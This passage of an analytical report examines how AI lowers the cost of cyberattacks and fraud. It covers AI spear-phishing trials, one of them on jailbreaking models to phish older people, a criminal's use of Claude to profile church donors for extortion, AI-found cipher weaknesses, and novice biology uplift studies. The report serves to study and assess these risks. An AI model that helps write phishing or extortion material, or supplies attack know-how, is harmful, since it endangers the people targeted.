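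Much of this work falls on very few people. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time. AI has brought them many more reports to check, not all of them useful. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Paid developers could set aside all other work to fix PHP2Shell, but a project run entirely by volunteers might have nobody who could.

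### Can defenders get there first?

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. They know their own code and can search it before they publish it, while attackers working from a patch have to wait until the patch is released. PHP's defenders had 71 days between Calif's report and the patches, and seem to have used that time well.

However, access to a model did not guarantee a quick fix. The PHP Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026 but made the flaw its top priority only after Calif and OpenAI reported it in August.

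Organisations benefit most when they or their suppliers get strong models early. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis, describes Project Glasswing as giving access to "a few major technology companies". Those companies' customers benefit too, without using the model themselves. A small business whose website sits behind Cloudflare or on a large cloud host may have been protected from PHP2Shell before its owner heard of it.

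People who run their own servers are worse off. PHP's developers publish source code, other organisations turn it into installable versions, and some users get PHP inside a package built on one of those versions. Each step can delay a fix. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of the release, people running servers were still working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and whether they had installed it. Many servers also run outdated versions of PHP (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). The PHP team helped to prepare fixes for versions it no longer supports, but the people running those servers still had to install them.

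A large effort to find flaws can harm those who patch late before it helps them. Microsoft's normal monthly batch was about 100 fixes, so a company that was always a month behind would have had about 100 published flaws left to patch. In October 2026 it would have had about 1,400, though many would have been in products it didn't use. The flaws were not new, but attackers could now study the patches for all of them.

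The extra danger would be temporary if defenders eventually ran out of serious flaws to find. The curl result gives some reason for hope, since a much stronger model found almost nothing in a program that people and other AI tools had already searched thoroughly. Most software has been searched far less, and its users may face years of large batches of patches before the flaws run out.

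## Are ordinary people and small organisations still too costly to target one by one?

Criminals who can't find an unpatched computer can try to deceive a user instead. Tailoring a deception to one person takes research, fluent writing and time to answer replies, so criminals mostly kept it for victims who had a lot to steal.

AI can now do much of the work of targeting people one by one. CivAI's January 2026 article *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* suggests that criminals may start giving ordinary people the kind of attention they used to reserve for millionaires. It argues that most stolen data has been hard to profit from, but that AI could pick out the most sensitive parts and tailor a threat to each person.

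### Phishing written for one person

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tailored phishing emails to four people by hand to measure the effort involved. Researching each person and writing the email took about 34 minutes. An AI tool they had built did the same job for about four cents.

They then sent phishing emails to 101 people, recruited mainly around universities and divided into four groups. Of those who got a generic email, 12% clicked on the link. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI had tailored without human help, and 56% when a person checked the AI's emails first.

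The trial had only about 25 people in each group, so it firmly establishes just that the targeted emails worked better than the generic one. The true difference between AI and the human experts could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, so the trial didn't compare AI with a person who tailors every message. The participants had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which gave the AI tool a head start.

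AI's clearest advantage was its cost. Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to money, a rate they borrowed from legitimate marketing, and that each success earns $136. If 54% of people click, the average email earns:

0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.73

A human expert who spends half an hour on each email would earn about $3.50 an hour, less than the Russian wage of $5.47 used for comparison. With AI, each email takes about a minute of a person's time, which raises earnings to about $100 an hour.

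These figures leave out the work that follows a click, such as using a stolen password and moving the money. Half an hour of that work per click would wipe out the AI user's profit at the Russian wage, as would less than four minutes at the average US wage.

Automated messages were getting high click rates before chatbots. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Seymour and Tully, whose tool chose likely victims and wrote to them about topics from their social media posts. Between 30% and 66% of those people clicked. So getting people to click may not have been the main obstacle, at least for criminals who could build such a tool.

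Later studies have tested parts of the 2024 result without repeating it. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. That is far below the 54% in the 2024 result, but these emails were based on templates, not on research into each person. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The study didn't test human-written emails, so it shows that AI-written phishing can fool older people, but not that it fools more of them than human-written phishing does.

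Accurate personal details do seem to help attackers. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written emails that they knew to be fake. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace, while the most personal also used the recipient's name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. With each of the three steps up in personalization, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%. If 20% said they would click on the least personal email, about 34% would say so for the most personal.

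Wrong or vague details made people suspicious, though, and an outsider may struggle to find out who is working with whom on what. Francia and colleagues got this information from the participants themselves. They also found that people who didn't intend to click were less likely to report the more personal emails, so a company would have less warning that somebody was targeting its staff.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a user study in which people rated AI-generated emails based on public social media posts as realistic and not very suspicious. The more personal an email seemed, the less they suspected it. Bad spelling is also becoming a less useful warning sign. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, reports that these emails contain fewer obvious language mistakes.

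### Personal questions, familiar voices and scanned documents

Many identity checks rely on impersonation being hard. When a bank asks for a mother's maiden name, for example, the protection depends on how much work it takes to find the answer.

That work is shrinking. Heiding and colleagues' tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets, usually after looking at two to five sources, and profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases. People at universities tend to have detailed public profiles, so the success rate would probably be lower for a plumber or a pensioner. But criminals can also use stolen records, which may include the answers to a bank's security questions. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles public complaints about internet crime, counts more than 67,000 about breaches of personal data in 2025.

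Criminals can also avoid the questions by getting the customer to help. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints about account takeovers, with reported losses of $360 million, an average of about $77,000 per complaint. It highlights cases in which criminals posed as a bank's support staff. Harder questions wouldn't stop this fraud, because the customer knows the answers.

A familiar voice used to be good evidence of who was calling. In what the FBI calls "distress" scams, criminals clone a relative's voice and pretend that the relative is in trouble and needs money. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025, a tiny part of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all internet crime. The total may be small because some victims didn't realise that the voice was a clone, or because criminals seldom need one, since a frightened grandparent may accept a poor imitation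 on a bad line.

A cloned voice can also help a criminal pose as a manager in business email compromise. Businesses linked AI to 135 of the 24,768 complaints about this crime in 2025. Those 135 complaints averaged about $224,000 in losses, compared with $123,000 for all such complaints. So the AI cases that victims recognised were unusually expensive, which doesn't suggest a move towards poorer targets. (A company that loses a lot of money may also investigate more thoroughly and be more likely to discover that AI was involved.)

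When members of the underground forums that Hughes and colleagues studied talked about voice cloning and faked video, it was mostly because they had seen them in the news. One man who sold sexual content using a false face said he answered customers in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, by live faked video. The researchers found no real discussion of anyone successfully using such tools for commercial fraud. They caution that criminals who are more professional may be using them without discussing it there.

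Some banks use software to recognise customers by voice, and a good voice clone could defeat it. We can't work out how often this happens from the FBI's published figures, because they don't show which identity check a criminal got past.

Scanned documents have a similar weakness, since a company that accepts a scan sees only a picture of the document. Scammers use AI to generate identification documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Hughes and colleagues found that people running romance scams commonly discussed how to evade identity checks on large social media sites. Forged documents could do more damage at banks, because an account in somebody else's name gives criminals a place to receive stolen money.

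Some institutions have responded by teaching people to spot fakes. The FBI and the American Bankers Association Foundation have published a guide to deepfake scams, and the FBI warns employers about job applicants whose lip movements don't match their speech. This advice will become less useful as the fakes improve. Heiding and Lermen recommend cryptographic proof of who sent a message, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake.

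### How much money people lost, and how much involved AI

Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025. The FBI also published a figure for AI-related losses for the first time:

| Type of crime | Reported losses | AI-related losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
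| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The AI share could be much too low. As PPC Land points out, it covers complaints that refer to AI, and the FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud don't realise AI was involved. The share could also be too high, because some complaints may mention AI for other reasons, such as an investment in a fake AI company. There is no figure for an earlier year, so we can't tell from this one whether AI-related fraud is growing.

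Even if the true share were several times higher than reported, most of the losses would not involve AI. At three times the reported figure, the share would be about 13%.

Americans aged 60 and over reported the largest losses of any age group, at $7.7 billion. This was 59% more than in 2024, and more than 12,000 of them lost over $100,000 each. AI-related fraud made up 4.5% of their losses, close to its share of losses overall, so the reported figures don't suggest that it affects older people disproportionately. AARP, an American organisation for older people, notes that the real losses are probably far higher because so many victims never report a fraud.

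### Small firms, schools and councils

If attackers were turning to smaller targets because it had become easier to tailor attacks, small firms should be catching up with large ones in how often they are attacked. The best official evidence is the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026). Its interviews took place between August and December 2025 and covered the previous 12 months, so the results largely predate the AI agents of 2026.

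43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack, the same as a year earlier but down from 50% the year before that. The rate was 42% for the smallest firms, 46% for small ones, 65% for medium-sized ones and 69% for large ones. DSIT and the Home Office say this pattern matches previous years. The true gap between smaller and larger firms may be narrower, because larger firms have more staff who can receive a malicious email and more specialists who can notice an attack, but there is no sign that the gap is closing.

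Phishing affected 38% of businesses, down from 42% two years earlier. The share that had noticed someone impersonating the organisation or its staff fell from 17% to 12%. Part of this fall might be due to better fakes going unnoticed. But a business usually finds out eventually when a fake has cost it money, and only 3% said a breach or attack had led to fraud.

The typical attack also did little financial damage. The median cost of a firm's most disruptive attack was £0. For the smallest firms, the costliest 5% of these attacks cost about £4,000 or more. A loss that size could still hurt a corner shop, and the survey can't measure rare, severe losses well. Among businesses that had noticed an attack, the share reporting lost revenue or a fall in share value rose from 2% to 5%.

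The survey doesn't estimate how many attacks used AI. In follow-up interviews, organisations said that phishing had become easier for attackers and that they thought they were receiving more of it. The survey results partly support this. Phishing didn't become more common among businesses as a whole, but the share of affected businesses that had experienced only phishing rose from 45% to 51%, probably because other kinds of attack declined.

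Secondary schools are the main exception. In a separate report on education, DSIT and the Home Office found that the share noticing a breach or attack rose from 60% to 73% in a year. Each sample had about 220 schools, which gives a margin of error of about nine points for the change, so the rise is probably real. Nearly all the affected schools had received phishing emails. Primary schools, at 49%, showed no significant change.

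Colleges and universities are attacked even more often, but some of their attackers are students. Among those that had noticed a breach or attack, the share in which students had got into files or networks without permission rose from 11% to 23%, though the samples are very small and the size of the increase is uncertain. Even without AI, students have a motive, free time and a legitimate account on the network, and a lack of skill may have been all that was stopping some of them.

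The survey doesn't include local councils. The FBI lists government facilities among the three sectors most affected by the most frequently reported kinds of ransomware in 2025, but this category covers much more than local government. It is therefore unclear whether attackers are moving towards councils in particular.

Individual cases show that criminals will use AI against targets that once seemed unlikely. CivAI cites a case reported by Anthropic in which someone used the company's Claude model to find sensitive information about a church's donors for an extortion attempt.

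### Does everyone now get a millionaire's attention?

Fraudsters were already targeting many people who are not rich individually before AI made it easy. In cryptocurrency investment scams, they build up a victim's trust, show them fake profits and persuade them to invest more and more. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion this way in 2025. Victims in their twenties lost an average of about $25,000.

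According to the FBI, organised gangs in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and use trafficked people as forced labour. Coercion therefore made the labour cheap before the gangs began using AI. Heiding and Lermen report that journalists they worked with found gangs forcing people in scam factories to use AI models. AI may let a gang talk to more victims with the same number of workers, or it may replace some of the workers without changing who gets targeted.

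Average losses offer a rough test of whether criminals are moving to poorer victims. Complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose 48% in 2025 while losses rose only 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%, to $117,000, as we would expect if the scams were spreading to people with less money. AI could explain such a spread by making conversations with victims cheaper, but so could an increase in forced workers. But among people aged 60 and over, the average loss from all internet crime rose by about 16%, which suggests that criminals were taking more from each victim and not mainly adding poorer ones.

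Collecting the money can still cost a lot. In some scams, criminals persuade victims to convert their savings into gold, then send a courier to collect it. The FBI received about 725 complaints about these couriers in 2025, with an average loss of about $430,000. AI can write the messages, but somebody still has to collect the gold, which is hard to justify for a victim with $2,000.

Payment in cryptocurrency avoids the journey, and cryptocurrency was involved in more than half of the losses reported to the FBI. But most people keep their money in a bank, which can still refuse a payment. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on one of Heiding and Lermen's emails told them that real scammers had recently persuaded him to send money, but his bank had declined the payment.

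Criminals who use AI also compete with one another for victims. The schemes where Hughes and colleagues found that AI made a difference already earned little per attempt. One method for selling AI-written e-books still took a lot of copying, editing and design work. Romance scammers complained that potential victims had become warier of automated messages, and some thought this had made contact with a real person more valuable.

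Heiding and colleagues also warn that the large profits they calculated may last only until people and companies adapt. But wariness protects people less when a scammer can keep up a convincing conversation for weeks, and a bank can't block payments that look ordinary without also blocking many honest ones. Risk has therefore probably risen most for people with a few thousand dollars that they can send within minutes. Targeting one of them was hardly worthwhile when it took an afternoon of a fraudster's time, but it may well be now that the computing costs a few cents.

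## Does rare specialist knowledge still protect ciphers, industrial plants and laboratories?

Very few people know how to break a modern cipher, damage a refinery through its control system or grow a dangerous microbe. AI doesn't affect these three fields equally, because an attack on a cipher consists entirely of information, whereas plants and laboratories contain physical things that somebody has to understand and handle.

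### Why cryptographers trust a cipher

A cipher scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it, and a digital signature proves who sent it. For nearly all schemes in use, nobody has proved that an expert couldn't break them. Cryptographers publish a design, invite each other to break it, and trust it more the longer it goes unbroken.

How much failed attempts to break a cryptographic scheme tell us about its strength depends on who is trying. If only a handful of specialists can analyse a new kind of scheme, years without a successful attack may mean that it is strong, or that the specialists were working on other things.

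HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if they became powerful enough. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for such schemes in 2022. In December 2025, Liu (2025), writing for NIST in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged reviewers to keep trying to break the candidates. HAWK was one of nine candidates that reached the third round in May 2026, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

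NIST chose HAWK for its strong performance and simple arithmetic, as quoted in the talk slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). But it also considered HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" a challenge, and cryptographers discussed that phrase in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

### The attack on HAWK

Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that cut HAWK's effective key size roughly in half. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find the attack. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on managing the project.

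The expected work of recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less. Larger keys were still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but made HAWK much less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, so they had more time than that to consider it. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so no system had to change.

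The case is strong evidence that AI can supply specialist knowledge its user lacks, but weaker evidence about what breaking a typical cipher would cost. The $100,000 doesn't include the researcher's time or any unsuccessful work on other schemes, and HAWK's novelty may have made it an unusually promising target. Human experts have also broken candidates late in the process. Anthropic mentions SIKE, an entry in an earlier NIST competition, which turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

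AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, is a useful comparison because experts have studied it since before NIST adopted it in 2001. Mythos Preview also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack doesn't affect the full cipher, and even against the weakened version it still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

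AI therefore made much more difference to the scheme that few people had studied. Anthropic argues that many ciphers now in use have received less scrutiny than they deserve, so some of them may be as vulnerable as HAWK, which had not been deployed. In July 2026, researchers from several universities and Anthropic released a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that five AI models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to 12 full-strength ones.

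Experts who can check the results are still scarce. Anyone could run the HAWK attack on a small key and see that it worked. The AES attack is too large to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in a method that the model had found in a week. Attackers have less need for this checking, because a successful attack shows that the method works.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

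RSA, one of the main systems for encrypting and signing internet traffic, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that multiply to make it. Researchers measure progress in factoring with a published list of challenge numbers. The record set in February 2020 stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored RSA-260 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Lu works for the AI company Cognition and had help from AI agents. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor a still larger number (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*).

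The old factoring record was a number of 829 bits (binary digits). Lu factored one of 862 bits, and 16 days later Weis factored one of 896. The second increase was about as large as the first, which had taken six and a half years. Weis used idle graphics processors, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

These records are evidence more of cheaper expert labour than of new mathematics. The agents adapted existing software to run on different hardware. People could have done this skilled, tedious work earlier, but perhaps nobody thought the record worth the trouble. The same reluctance to do tedious work has protected many flawed programs from attack.

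How close this comes to the keys that people actually use depends on how fast the difficulty grows. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that factoring RSA-260 is about as hard as guessing a 74-bit key. The standard formula for such estimates, in which L is the length of the RSA key in bits, is:

security in bits = (1.923 × ∛(L ln 2) × ∛((ln(L ln 2))²) − 4.69) / ln 2

This gives about 75 bits of security for RSA-896, 80 for a 1,024-bit key and 110 for a 2,048-bit key. Each extra bit of security doubles the work, so a 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896, which was factored in September, while a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard.

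RSA keys of 1,024 bits are obsolete but still turn up in old equipment. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that DeepMind's agents and a group of cryptographers found two ways in November to attack these keys with fewer resources. Longer keys remain secure against these attacks. But the formula assumes that attackers use the best published method, so a better method could make it far too optimistic.

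### The dispute over pausing the research

By December 2026 AI had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had found some while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were mathematical, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards. They didn't name the affected ciphers. Outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries break these ciphers or only weaken them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

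Official statements were hard to reconcile. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat", but the same day it said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Two days later the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

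The argument for a pause is that people who lack the skill to develop an attack on a common cipher could still steal and use one, and no patch would stop them. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Replacing a cipher everywhere takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving their own systems to the new standards and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Anyone who records messages encrypted with the old cipher in the meantime can read them later.

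The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that trust in a cipher comes from its surviving attack, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is common among cryptographers. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her to defend their own work.

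Whether a pause helps defenders depends on how soon somebody else would find the same weaknesses. It gives defenders valuable time if rivals are a year behind, but if rivals are only a few weeks behind, it mainly prevents defenders from learning what to replace. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could too. But both had unreleased models that were probably among the strongest in the world, so a rival with weaker models might need much longer.

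The companies have made this knowledge easier to produce and are now, in effect, trying to keep it scarce. They have restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and said they are strengthening safeguards meant to stop their models from helping with such attacks.

Pimpale (2026) is more pessimistic, warning in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that replacement ciphers may not last either. Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, but it depends on unproven assumptions that Pimpale warns AI could overturn. Cryptographers know only a few kinds of mathematical problem that it can be built on. Ciphers like AES, which need a shared secret, don't depend on such problems and look harder to break.

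### Access to a plant and knowledge of it

Waterworks, refineries and power grids use small computers called controllers to operate pumps, valves and switches. An intruder who reaches a controller can change its settings, but to cause serious damage on purpose, the intruder usually has to understand the physical process, including what the equipment can withstand and how the safety systems and operators will react. Much of this knowledge applies to only one site.

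A sewage spill in Australia in 2000 illustrates how much such knowledge matters. Vitek Boden knew the sewage control system in Maroochy, Queensland, because he had worked for the contractor that installed it. He had a grudge against the local council, which had turned him down for a job. Acting alone, he interfered with the system repeatedly and spilled about 800,000 litres of raw sewage.

Outsiders have needed far more preparation. In December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. According to a US government alert, the attack was coordinated and probably followed extensive reconnaissance. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over it. Power returned within hours, partly because staff could operate switches by hand.

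Even a state's experts can make mistakes when attacking an industrial plant. In 2022 the US Department of Justice charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over a 2017 attack on a foreign refinery. Prosecutors said the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. Instead, it caused a fault, and the safety systems shut the refinery down twice.

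Groups with little skill have reached industrial controls that owners had left exposed to the internet. In a December 2025 advisory, CISA and its partners described pro-Russian activists who looked for easy targets and often misunderstood the processes they were trying to disrupt. Some had caused physical damage, but they could not predict the effects of their actions. Earlier intrusions at American water utilities had made a few tanks overflow.

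Attackers who use simple methods are not always amateurs. In 2023 a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into controllers at American water utilities, many of which were protected by only a default password. The break-ins are therefore a misleading guide to how many unskilled people are attacking plants.

AI could increase the number of people who reach the controls. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an August 2026 open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies expected water plants and hospitals to face more attacks as advanced hacking became cheaper. This is a forecast, and several signatories sell AI or security products, but it fits the falling cost of breaking into ordinary computers.

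There is less evidence that AI can supply knowledge of the industrial process. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of multi-step attacks included a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. The newest models in the study, released by February 2026, completed fewer than two steps on average, though they got much further in the company network. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, so this result may not reflect what current models can do.

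A model can also explain a manual or an engineering diagram to someone who has stolen one. This would make general engineering knowledge much less scarce, but it wouldn't reveal a valve that sticks or a change that the staff never wrote down. An attacker who would settle for any kind of disruption doesn't need such details.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "we can know more than we can tell". In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None had succeeded from published descriptions alone, and each had needed contact with somebody who had already built one.

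Biology requires a lot of know-how that written procedures don't convey. A person following a procedure may not notice that something looks wrong or know which of a dozen small differences caused a failure. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the need for such know-how held back even state weapons programmes with large budgets, and that the know-how spreads poorly when secrecy keeps staff apart.

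The best-known failure is the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured thousands by releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The programme had run for years by then. The cult had a great deal of money, its own facilities and members with scientific degrees, and the police largely left it alone, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

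Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of the cult for a study published by the Center for a New American Security. They concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was an important reason for the failure. The head of the biological work had postgraduate training in biology but little relevant practical experience. The cult also assigned jobs based on loyalty, limited the work to very few people and discouraged members from reporting bad news to the leader.

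These causes are hard to separate, since a better-run group might have learned from its mistakes. But the chemical programme had the same leader and the same secrecy and still produced a weapon that killed people, so bad management can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two programmes faced different technical problems.

Attackers with little skill can still do harm. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated food in local restaurants and made 751 people ill, though nobody died. As with exposed controls at water plants, people who probably couldn't have managed a catastrophic attack were able to carry out a crude one.

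### What happened when novices had AI in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, tested whether AI could replace some of this experience. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biological tasks in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet.

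Few people completed the core sequence of tasks, whether they had AI (5.2%) or not (6.6%). These percentages correspond to about four people and five, a difference too small to be meaningful. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

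The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 AI models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in two months. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, and the models available at the end of 2026 are much stronger.

Computer-based studies have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices difficult biology questions and planning problems. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI also did better than experts who had only the internet.

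The contrast suggests that novices' main difficulty in the laboratory was carrying out the work rather than finding out what to do. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed and the computer-based study used newer models. Participants in that study could also score well by copying a model's answers, while those in the laboratory had to do the physical work themselves.

RAND's trial of novice hackers also found little effect from chatbots, and within months an AI agent could complete the same challenges itself. AI can't take over biology in quite the same way while a person still has to do the physical work. A failed experiment may also waste a week and the materials, whereas an agent can fix a mistake in code and try again in a minute.

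### How long will physical work stay difficult?

An exploit kit worked for any customer because each copy was identical and so were the browsers it attacked. An attack on a cipher would work just as well when copied. A written laboratory procedure can also be copied exactly, but each new user has to make it work with their own equipment. Some routine laboratory steps are now sold as ready-made kits, but buyers still need practice to use several together.

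Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that experts exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. They think much of what people call tacit can be put into words, and that AI models can already guide people through technical work. The Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical laboratory problems, provides some support for this view. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, each of whom answered questions in their own specialities.

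The test gives the model a clear description, and sometimes a picture, of what went wrong. People who expect the barrier to last can reply that a novice may not notice the problem or know what to describe. Models given live video of the work could help novices by pointing out mistakes as they happen. Such models seem likely to arrive sooner than robots that can do everything a skilled technician does.

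Automated laboratories could remove the need for manual laboratory skill. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, had designed more than 36,000 reactions and reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40%. People still prepared materials and looked after the machines. Ginkgo could also see what it was being asked to make and refuse, so an outsider would need the company's cooperation or their own laboratory.

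## Do the law, insurance and professional norms assume that capable attackers are few?

Most attackers, unlike Ginkgo's customers, don't need anyone's permission, so society deals with them in other ways. Police arrest some of them, investigators try to identify who was behind an attack, insurers spread the cost, and professions teach their members not to misuse what they know. All of this is easier when few people are capable of a serious attack.

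### How many hackers do the police catch?

The police in England and Wales catch very few attackers. The figures below cover computer misuse, which mainly means hacking and malware. The first is a survey estimate for individuals by the Office for National Statistics, and the others come from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*.

| Computer misuse, year to March 2025 | Number |
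|---|---|
| Estimated incidents | 692,000 |
| Offences reported | 55,576 |
| Offences referred to a police force | 2,202 |
| Offences that led to a charge or summons | 61 |

There was about one charge for every 900 reported computer misuse offences, compared with one for every 18 home burglaries. The comparison is rough, because some of the charges relate to earlier years and the Metropolitan Police had trouble submitting its data. But these problems are unlikely to explain a fifty-fold difference. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) has no newer figures for computer misuse, because the police were changing their reporting system.

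Catching a suspect is harder than convicting one. According to The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019), prosecutors won nearly 90% of hacking cases in the latest year it covered, but had brought only 422 cases in a decade. In 2024–25, 197 offences under the Computer Misuse Act reached a first court hearing, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025). That is more than the 61 in the table, perhaps because one defendant can face several charges and some cases don't start with a public report.

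Many people convicted of cybercrime are not hackers in the usual sense. Williamson (2025) analysed a Cambridge University database in *Police 100 Times More Likely Than Average Person to Be Convicted* and found that police officers and staff who had misused police records made up 42% of cybercrime convictions in 2024. They already had access to the records, so they needed little skill. Police forces can investigate their own staff fairly easily, so the figure doesn't mean that police employees commit 42% of cybercrime.

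The situation in the United States seems similar. *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report by the think tank Third Way, estimated that less than 1% of malicious cyber incidents led to enforcement action. Lawfare explains that the estimate divides arrests by incidents. One person can cause hundreds of incidents, so the estimate may understate the share of criminals who get caught.

The police would struggle with many more attackers. Fraud and computer misuse offences in England and Wales rose 88% in five years, while the staff assigned to them grew 31%, according to IT Brief UK's *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (2026). Offences per member of staff therefore rose about 44%. Most of these offences are fraud. Computer misuse against individuals was about 55% lower in the Office for National Statistics survey for the year to March 2026 than in 2017, so weak enforcement has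 not led to a steady rise in hacking.

### Why it helps when attackers share a supplier

Since the police can't catch most attackers individually, they often target the services that attackers share. The takedown of LockBit and the arrests of the Lurk gang each affected many criminals at once. Vu and colleagues explain that competition tends to concentrate such services among a few providers. Removing equipment that many sellers share can disrupt them all, whereas arresting one of those sellers may help the others.

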